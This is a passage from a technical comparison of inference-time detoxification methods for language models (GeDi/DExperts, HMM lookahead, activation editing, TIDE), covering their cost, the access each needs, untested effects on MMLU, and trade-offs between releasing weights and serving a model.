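| GeDi or DExperts | Minutes to 16 hours per attribute | 2 to 3 times as long | Token probabilities |
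| HMM lookahead | One HMM, then about 10 seconds per attribute | 1.10 to 1.14 times as long | Token probabilities; internal state in the newer version |
| Activation editing | A probe or a short word list | One small adjustment per edited neuron | Activations |
| TIDE | Tuning of its settings | Up to 9 seconds, against about 1 for RAD | Input embeddings and a scorer |

The ten seconds for HMM lookahead don't include training the HMM. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained theirs on ten million sampled sequences and used separate HMMs for detoxification and CommonGen, so reuse across tasks has limits. Once the HMM exists, lookahead adds 10% to the computation for each reply. If fine-tuning takes as much computation as generating ten million replies, lookahead uses more only after a hundred million replies. A service that switches often between attributes would save even more computation with lookahead.

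All the generation-time methods here need more access than an ordinary text interface provides. A customer who can only send prompts and receive text can't edit activations, adjust embeddings or reweight the whole vocabulary, so rejection sampling is the practical choice.

These comparisons measure toxicity, fluency and diversity, but not knowledge or reasoning, so they also don't show that leaving the weights alone protects a model's other abilities. In the experiments of Meng and colleagues, reweighting with the auxiliary model lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy more than adaptive fine-tuning did, although it changed no weights. Running MMLU with HMM lookahead switched on would show whether it does better or worse.

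Persistence matters most when a developer releases the weights. Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model gets its lower toxicity by default, but lookahead and activation editing work only if the user also runs the extra software. A company that serves the model on its own computers can run that software for every reply, and it can adjust the strength of the intervention or replace a faulty classifier without retraining the language model.
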